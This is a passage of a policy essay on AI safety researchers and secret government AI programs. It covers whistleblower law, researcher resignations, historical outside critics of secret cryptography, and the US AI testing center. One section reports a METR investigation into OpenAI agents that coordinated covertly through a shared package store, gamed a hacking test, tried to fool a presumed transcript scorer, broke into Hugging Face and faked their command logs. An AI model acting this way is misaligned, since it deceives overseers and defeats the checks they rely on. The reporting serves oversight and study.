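Every large federal department has an inspector general, who can investigate, demand documents and report to Congress, but cannot order anyone to stop training a model. The president can dismiss inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including those at Defense and Energy, the departments most likely to run an AGI program. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving proper notice, but did not reinstate them.

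The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out how employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to Congress. They first report to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can still go to the committees, but must first say so and follow the agency's instructions for contacting them securely.

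In 2019, the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. He released it only after the delay had become a public scandal. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide which complaints are urgent, but a committee still cannot demand a complaint it doesn't know about.

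Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not protect anyone from reprisal. President Obama added protection by directive in 2012, Congress put much of it into law in 2014, and a 2018 law extended it to intelligence contractors. Officials may not dismiss people or revoke their clearances for reporting through approved channels. People who think they have been punished this way can appeal to an inspector general and then to a panel of other inspectors general. Like other clearance appeals, the process stays within the executive branch.

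### A danger that breaks no law

A safety researcher's concern would often not involve anything illegal, because few laws limit how dangerous a model may be. Whether the concern qualified for whistleblower protection would depend on which law covered the researcher.

| Law | Whom it covers | Would a dangerous but legal model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (1989) | Most civilian federal employees outside the intelligence agencies | Yes, if it poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety |
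| Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (1998) | Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies | Possibly, as a "serious or flagrant problem" in an intelligence activity |
| Reprisal protections (2012 to 2018) | Intelligence staff and people with clearances | Yes, on much the same terms as the 1989 act, if reported to an approved recipient |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors of private employers | Yes, if the employer failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" |

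In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) are more optimistic than Hastings-Woodhouse about proving a "substantial and specific danger," and point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. In 2010, a federal appeals court set out the factors for judging such a danger in the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who lost her job after telling a newspaper that her force was too small to keep Washington's parks safe. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it would come and how bad it would be. It said a harm that could happen only under speculative conditions should not count.

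A tester who saw a model break out of its closed environment the night before would probably meet that standard. A researcher who believes the training method will eventually produce a model with hidden goals might not, even though such a model is the greater danger. Researchers would therefore do better to report a particular test, with its date and result, than a general theory.

The 1998 act has two further limits. It covers only intelligence activities, and an AGI program run by the Energy Department might not qualify. It also excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters," and a program's director could easily describe a dispute about acceptable risk that way. Suppose the director and the tester agree that there is a 2 percent chance of losing control of the next model, but the director wants to train it anyway and the tester objects. They disagree only about whether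 to accept the risk, which looks a lot like a difference of opinion about policy.

Even a complaint that qualified would need a reader who understood it. Rockefeller told Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and most members of the intelligence committees could say the same about AI. The committees could fix this by hiring a few cleared AI specialists before a program began.

### The proposed AI law

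Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It went to the Senate's health and labor committee, whose chairman later received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to Grassley's office in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider its best chance of a vote. By mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had only been approved by the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. If the proposal does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce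 it.

It would help employees of AI companies considerably. The Senate text would protect them when they tell a regulator, a member of Congress or their own managers about a danger they reasonably believe the company is mishandling. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, after 180 days without a decision, sue and have a jury trial. Those who won would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. By comparison, California's AI law protects reports of dangers only if they involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and late amendments narrowed whom it covers, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

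The proposal would do much less for people in a classified program. It defines an employer as someone engaged in commerce and never mentions government agencies, so it would probably not protect a direct federal employee. It might cover a researcher at an absorbed company. But the proposal protects only "lawful" acts and contains no rules for classified information, so the researcher would still need some other law to determine who may hear the secret. A jury could also reinstate the researcher but could not restore the clearance that the job required.

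### Two public resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after working on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt "locked in a race to get there first." He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of rivals, but expected the pressure to cut corners to grow. He also said that models routinely notice when someone is testing them.

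Two of Coxon's former colleagues, who still worked at Anthropic, made his account much harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another team leader, posted that more senior employees tend to be more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

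Congress reacted to Coxon's resignation within days. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to Semafor's sources, three senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill largely because of the resignation. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that two other senators pressed their leaders for a vote on a different AI bill. Coxon's timing was good, though. He spoke weeks after the public learned that AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked a real company, and more than 1,300 laboratory employees had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow down automated AI development. Other researchers had given similar warnings and received far less attention.

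David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a month later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that the company's trial-and-error approach guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures grow as the models improve. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow planning. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

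Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture. He said he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes, according to excerpts in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He concluded that incentives to be safe have to come partly from outside the company.

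OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its testing systems and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It had canceled a model's launch that week, but because the model failed the company's safety tests, not because of Robinson's essay. His resignation had a smaller visible effect than Coxon's, even though he had been better placed to see how the company handled safety.

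### What a cleared employee could have said

A cleared employee might have been allowed to publish the vaguest parts of both statements. Reviewers would have had little reason to remove Coxon's opinion that the builders were in a race, or Robinson's wish for the habits of a nuclear plant. But they could have removed Coxon's remark about models detecting tests, since it describes what secret models can do. Robinson could use his strongest example, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the victim was an outside company and the story was already public. If agents had broken into another part of a closed government network, perhaps nobody outside would have known.

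The review could also have taken weeks or months, whereas Coxon's post, his colleagues' replies and the first reports of a new Senate bill all came within about three days. Hubinger and Marks would have needed permission too, so they could not have confirmed his account so quickly. Without their confirmation, readers would have had to take the word of someone who had been at Anthropic for four months.

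Company employees are not entirely free to speak. OpenAI fired two safety researchers, including Aschenbrenner, over alleged leaks in 2024, and reportedly dismissed three more in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Also in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists reported it. Bad publicity can persuade a company to drop such an agreement, but violating a government security agreement can lead to criminal prosecution.

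### Quiet resignations

People who favor joining can reply that a resignation can be useful even if it is not public. The program's director will know who left and why. Leaving is also a sacrifice, so it shows that the researcher meant what they said, which a complaint alone may not.

A resignation is most convincing when the director had underestimated how strongly the staff felt, and less so when the director has already heard the argument and rejected it. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in 2024 after telling its executives and board what he thought they needed to do. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* quotes an observer who inferred that they had not been listening. That is a guess, and Brundage was polite about the company. But a director who finds an objector tiresome may be relieved to see them go. A quiet resignation is more persuasive if the researcher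 first asks for one specific change and several irreplaceable colleagues are also prepared to leave over it, as Comey's were.

Former insiders can still discuss public information, and people may listen to them because of where they worked. Bethe and Garwin used public physics to criticize missile defense, and Sakharov wrote about nuclear war for nearly two decades after he lost his access. A former insider could likewise use public information to criticize AI safety tests.

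Former insiders' authority has limits, however. Leaked information usually remains classified, so a former insider is not allowed to confirm even an accurate newspaper story about the program. The program's officials can also answer that the critic has not seen the latest model. Sakharov's knowledge of hydrogen bombs stayed useful for decades because the physics did not change, but a safety researcher who waits six months for a review could be describing a model that the program has already replaced.

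## What outside critics achieved without access

Outside critics have to find faults in secret work they mostly can't see. Cryptographers and seismologists did this several times between the 1970s and the 1990s, and the cases where they were wrong or too late are as useful to study as their successes.

### The price of a 56-bit key

In March 1975 the National Bureau of Standards published a proposed cipher for federal agencies to use on unclassified computer data. IBM had designed it with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes. The Bureau adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and banks and other businesses used it too. A DES key is 56 bits long, and anyone who finds it can read the messages. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the NSA had tried to persuade IBM to accept a 48-bit key, and they compromised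 on 56 bits.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, thought a 56-bit key was too short. Diffie suspected that the NSA did not want a national standard it could not break. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls first estimating that a machine to find a key within a week would cost $650 million. By the time he and Hellman published their design in June 1977, the estimate had fallen to $20 million for a machine that would take a day.

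Anyone could check Diffie and Hellman's arithmetic. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. They imagined a machine with a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond, for a total of a trillion keys a second. Trying every key would take 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours, and finding the right one would take 10 hours on average. Spread over five years, the machine's $20 million price comes to about $11,000 a day. At two keys a day, each key would cost roughly $5,000.

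Diffie presented the design in August 1976 at a workshop the Bureau held for specialists from industry, universities and government. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, records that one group estimated the cost of a similar machine. The group agreed with Diffie about the speed of a million such chips, but put the price of each chip at $50 rather than $10 and disagreed with him about when anyone could make one fast enough.

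| | Diffie and Hellman | The Bureau's workshop | Machine built in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | $72 million | Under $250,000 |
| Keys tested per second | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 90 billion |
| Time to try every key | 20 hours | 20 hours | About 9 days |
| Earliest date | Soon, with existing technology | 1990, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of success | 1998 |

At a second workshop that September, one participant estimated that the machine would cost $200 million and predicted that nobody would ever build it. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that the group found 56 bits adequate for business and favored adopting the standard. Users who needed more security could encrypt their data twice.

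In 1997, volunteers using computers across the internet found a DES key in five months. Officials still maintained that breaking DES was slow and expensive, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, worked with two companies to build a machine to do it. According to the *DES Key Search Project*, the machine tested 90 billion keys a second. In July 1998 it won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities.

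The 1998 machine proved that the key was too short for a standard that people would use for decades, but not that $20 million would have been enough in 1976. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) describes a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average, or about $350,000 for each trillion keys tested per second. If the cost of computing had halved every two years since 1976, testing a trillion keys per second would have cost about $125 million then. This rough projection suggests that the officials may have been closer on the price, but the critics were right about the more important question of how long the standard would stay safe.

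### The suspicious tables

The critics also complained about eight tables inside the cipher, called S-boxes. Each replaces six bits with four, and without them an attacker could solve the whole cipher with simple algebra. The tables were public, and anyone who studied them could see that the numbers were not random. At the September workshop, one participant said that he could find no weakness in the pattern, but that it looked like the kind that might hide a trapdoor, a secret shortcut for reading messages.

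IBM's designer replied that random tables would have been less secure. He would not explain how he had chosen the numbers, because some of his criteria matched ones the government had classified. Most participants believed him, but some disliked having a public standard with secret reasons behind it.

He was telling the truth. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which they later set out in full in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993). An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for output differences that occur more often than chance would produce. These patterns reveal parts of the key. The S-boxes turned out to resist the attack much better than random tables would have.

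IBM's team had known about the attack in the 1970s. *DES S-box Generator*, by De Meyer and Vaudenay, recounts that the team kept its design criteria secret until 1994, when one of its members, Don Coppersmith, published them. Coppersmith calculated in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that an attacker would have to get the target to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of specially chosen messages.

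The suspicion was reasonable, since the NSA had pushed for a shorter key and nobody would explain the tables, known as S-boxes. Critics could count the possible keys from public facts, but they could not tell whether the S-boxes had been secretly strengthened or weakened, because that required a branch of mathematics outsiders did not yet have. They could eventually settle the question because the tables were public.

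### A 16-bit checksum

In April 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but let investigators with legal authority listen in. The NSA designed its cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Before two chips could communicate, each had to send the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Eighty bits held the key for that call, encrypted with a second key that the government also kept. Another 32 gave the chip's serial number, and the last 16 were a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest so that the receiver could detect a false field.

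Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wondered what stopped someone from using the strong cipher while sending a useless access field. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalls that the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him a card containing a computer version of the chip, and agreed that he could publish what he found. The NSA did not tell him how Skipjack worked. He connected the card to his computer and experimented.

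The receiving chip could check only the checksum, not the encrypted key or the serial number, because it did not have the other chip's secret key. The checksum had 16 bits, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could therefore try random fields on their own chip until it accepted one, then send that field with the message. The receiver's chip would decrypt normally, but investigators who opened the field would find nonsense. The search took about 42 minutes on average, according to Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. That was too slow for most phone calls but not a serious problem for email.

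Blaze sent his paper to the NSA before publishing it, and his contacts there took it well. Some AT&T executives did not, because AT&T was the only company selling a full Clipper product. But the managers of Bell Laboratories defended him. *The New York Times* reported the flaw at the top of its front page in June 1994.

The government had abandoned the whole approach by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened this, but he also thinks Clipper would have failed without it. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and buyers had little reason to pay for a special chip when ordinary software could encrypt their data almost free.

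### Listening near the Soviet test site

Instruments thousands of miles away can record the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion, so outside seismologists could study Soviet tests without Soviet help. Their work was relevant to whether those tests broke the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty, the question on which Livermore's experts had disagreed with the Reagan administration.

The difficulty was estimating an explosion's power from the size of its tremor. The hot, fractured rock under Nevada absorbs seismic waves more than the old, hard rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does. A Soviet test therefore measured perhaps 0.35 higher on the magnitude scale at distant stations than an American test of the same power. A tenfold increase in power raises the magnitude by roughly 0.75, so someone who ignored the difference in rock would mistake a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons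 for one of about 440. The government made some allowance for the difference, but many seismologists thought the allowance was too small.

Verifying a complete ban would also require detecting very small tests, for which distant instruments were less useful. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near both countries' test sites, access that no government negotiator had ever secured. In July, American university scientists had the first station running in Kazakhstan, roughly 100 to 150 miles from the Soviet test site.

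The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, so the stations recorded earthquakes and other background signals. The ground was very quiet, and high-frequency waves traveled through it unusually well. In September 1987 Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons, and the Americans' instruments recorded them clearly. The larger explosion was 1/7,500 of the treaty limit.

These results strengthened the case that stations inside the Soviet Union could detect even small violations of a test ban, and weakened the argument that the Soviets would never let foreigners monitor them. But detecting a small explosion does not show whether it was nuclear or a mining blast. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that monitors could catch secret tests above about 10 kilotons with high confidence, but not those below one or two. It also found the Soviet tests consistent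 with the 150-kiloton limit.

The project had some political effect. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for most nuclear tests, though it gave up the provision that October, before Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1988 the two governments officially measured each other's tests. A treaty banning all tests took until 1996.

The stations also depended on Soviet permission. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its military had the American instruments switched off during the explosions. Outsiders still had the weaker evidence from seismometers in Norway, which the Soviets could not switch off.

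### What outsiders could examine in AI

In all these cases the critics had something to examine: a published cipher, a card that a computer could query, or ground tremors. They did not need the secret documents, but they could not have done much with official assurances alone. Critics might have less to examine with a secret AI model, because its owner could keep the weights and test results on a closed network, where nobody outside could query the model.

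For critics without access to a government program's systems, the nearest substitute is a model that a company has released. They can test it thousands of times, much as Matt Blaze tested his encryption card, and learn how it behaves without knowing how it works. The company can end that access at any time, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models in June 2026.

Access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, is harder to revoke. A critic with the weights can look inside the model, retrain it and remove its refusals. But open-weight models usually lag behind the best private ones. If a test for deception fails on an open-weight model, the program's officials can reply that their model is different. To answer them, the critic would need to know how the program trains its models.

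Outsiders can look for evidence of a program's computing power in satellite photographs and electricity records. Suppose these suggest that a secret data center holds a million chips, each capable of a quadrillion operations a second. If the program used 40 percent of that capacity for 100 days, it could train a model with about 3.5 × 10^27 operations. An outsider could compare this figure with those for earlier models and guess whether the program was training something much larger. But the chips might be running thousands of copies of an old model instead, and the estimate would not show whether a new model obeys its operators.

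A model that attacks someone else's computers also leaves traces on them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this. Hugging Face had evidence on its own servers and cut the agents off on July 13. But Hugging Face could not learn from its records why the agents had attacked, because that required reading the agents' reasoning.

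### METR's six days at OpenAI

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026, describes the terms in unusual detail.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the material.

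METR could not question the model responsible for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI describes it as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, and told METR that its own researchers had lost access too. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered. Its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but METR could not investigate either. The agreement covered seven questions and left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published report.

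METR found that the trouble began with a test, ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular weakness to break into a program and retrieve a "flag," data proving that it had succeeded. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages. It created a folder there whose name was a request for help, and others replied in the same way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart eventually used the store as a message board.

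*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not running such a scorer, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scorer worked. Some learned to fake the record of their own commands, and METR found such fakes, all small trials, in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

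The investigation improved on the company's first account. In July OpenAI had said its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's explanation matters for preventing a repeat, because a company that believed its agents broke in only to get the answers might respond only by hiding the answers better.

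More access also let METR correct its own mistakes. For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI then provided nearly 1,200 chosen by a broader search. The investigators checked the new set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Until their third visit, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, but it was the name of an agent organizing much of the work.

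The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of them. About 5 percent of the agents involved ran on Sol. It made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied.

### An investigation by permission

Some readers thought METR should not have called its work independent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one objected that OpenAI could refuse to invite METR back if it disliked the report. Another complained that nobody outside OpenAI had investigated how the agents took control of its systems. A third defended OpenAI, pointing out that it had let the investigators return twice when the first data proved inadequate.

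METR stands by its findings and says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions without the report disclosing it. But it concedes that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in drafting and editing. An outside critic who depends on future invitations therefore faces some of the same pressure as an adviser who wants to keep a security clearance.

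Even when a company gives outsiders access, they can still have to rely on its word. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning, but its *Progress Report* (2025) says that METR's confidence in the results also depended on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Kokotajlo's proposal to give thousands of outside researchers access to internal models would reduce this dependence, because those researchers could check many of the answers themselves.

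One of the LessWrong readers wanted investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board can demand evidence and publish its own conclusions even if the airline objects. Congress could create a similar body for AI companies. But in a classified program its investigators would need clearances, so they would no longer be outside critics. The law could at least require them to publish, within a fixed time, whether a model had escaped or attacked anyone.

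METR's report came out 44 days after the attack ended, whereas 22 years passed between Diffie's warning and the machine that proved him right. The Bureau heard him out in 1976 but adopted the short key anyway, and the government did not choose a replacement for DES until 2000. Diffie expected people to keep using the old cipher for decades because they had spent so much on equipment for it. Critics of a secret AGI program could not safely wait 22 years, and its managers would also have expensive equipment and a schedule to protect.

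## What happened to AI researchers who joined government testing bodies

Since 2023, Britain and the United States have both set up institutes to test advanced AI models, where safety researchers can work for a government without building AI for it. Both institutes hired people from the leading laboratories. The experience of these hires is the closest available evidence of how a government treats the safety researchers it employs.

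Unlike researchers in an AGI program, staff at a testing institute examine models that companies have built, so they do little to speed up AI. Most of their work has been unclassified, so they should also be freer to speak than a program's insiders. They probably have less bargaining power, because an AGI program would stall without its researchers, while AI companies could carry on without the testers.

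### The American institute's first years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that specializes in measurement. In April 2024 Paul Christiano, one of the best-known people in the field, became the institute's head of AI safety. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, and had helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers.

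The institute had no power to make companies cooperate, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with it that August. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model from each company before release. The two institutes published their results.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The center continued testing and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often gave the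 center versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do when they did not refuse. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allowed testing in classified facilities.

CAISI's researchers had access that most outside critics lacked, even under an administration that disliked the institute's original purpose. Staying through the change of president probably looked like a good decision to someone who had joined in 2024.

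### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the center. He had been at Anthropic since December 2024, and before that he worked at OpenAI, where he studied how weaker supervisors could control stronger models. He was out of the job four days after he started.

A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two accounts are compatible, since the department gave no reason for its decision, and neither includes an allegation of wrongdoing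 by Burns.

Burns's case shows that a researcher who resigns from an AI company to take a government post could lose both jobs within a week, a risk not seen in the history of weapons scientists. Oppenheimer's critics objected to advice he had given, but Burns had barely had time to give any. Most people qualified to lead such a center have worked at one of a few AI companies, and any of those companies could fall out with a president.

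His replacement was Chris Fall, a science administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had since been a vice president at MITRE.

### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, moved much of the government's AI testing toward the security agencies.

One is a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The other directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, according to a letter from Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina. The same agencies set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."

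The NSA's director therefore both sets the standards and judges whether they are met. The Federation of American Scientists objected to combining these roles when it proposed outside research centers as assessors. According to Budd, the director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A company might never see enough of the test to notice a mistake that gave its model too low a score.

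Within about a week, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

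Officials also kept the framework secret. They finished it by early August and went through it with selected companies, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they did not intend to publish it. Companies outside the process, members of Congress and allied governments would have to guess at its contents. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the national cyber director's office later declined to hand over key documents.

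### Reasons for secrecy and two objections

The administration had a serious reason to be careful. Officials worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker can learn from a detailed report on such a model which safeguard fails and what the model will do once that safeguard has failed. A foreign intelligence service can use the report to work out which model is most worth stealing. If the benchmarks became public, companies could train models to score below the threshold without making them less dangerous.

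The NSA also knows far more about cyberattacks than a measurement agency does. Budd, who wanted publication to resume, praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American AI.

In his letter of June 26, Budd argued that CAISI's public reports help the companies and research groups that look for weaknesses in models. For example, the center had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that American businesses could avoid them. He asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together and to let the center publish "to the extent possible."

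Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, raised a narrower objection in an August letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He noted that under Trump's own 2025 AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda and, as appropriate, publish the results. The center had reportedly stopped publishing them. Khanna asked why, and asked the department to justify the removal of two directors and the block on model reports.

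The security argument supports withholding some of what CAISI found, but officials withheld much more than that. Khanna's example is hard to explain on security grounds, because a report that a Chinese chatbot avoids discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre would not help a hacker. The danger of publishing a benchmark also doesn't explain why the public cannot see the framework's rules on confidentiality or on which "trusted partners" get early access. The government could also publish a short conclusion and keep the method secret, as JASON did with its 1995 study of nuclear testing.

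### Another departure and another name

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. That may be true, although the department had called him the center's "next Director" in its April statement without mentioning a time limit. Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director, and the department said it expected to name a permanent one within weeks.

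In September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 12, 2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move from the center's offices to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI. Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center six months earlier, so the move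 may have formalized an existing arrangement.

Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story on November 8 as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It reported that critics feared political staff could alter or bury a finding to please the AI industry, while others thought the center might gain influence and money from being closer to the president.

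A researcher who works down the corridor from the national cyber director can warn him about a model the same afternoon. People who favor joining hope for this kind of access. But the director had also told the center to stop publishing, so if he ignored the warning, the researcher could not make it public in a report.

### What the staff still did

On July 17, about five weeks after the halt, the center released a 21-page evaluation of a Chinese model, so ABC News went too far in describing the center as having "stopped publishing its research." CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its general abilities were similar to those of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of one released four months earlier. Later in July, CAISI and its British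 counterpart published a joint finding that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Anyone could already download both models, so the reports revealed little secret information.

The staff also went on testing American models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new model a few days before the government's June order led the company to switch it off. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer, a news site whose main funder also pays for AI safety work, concluded that the evaluations had little effect. The decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed for the model's return.

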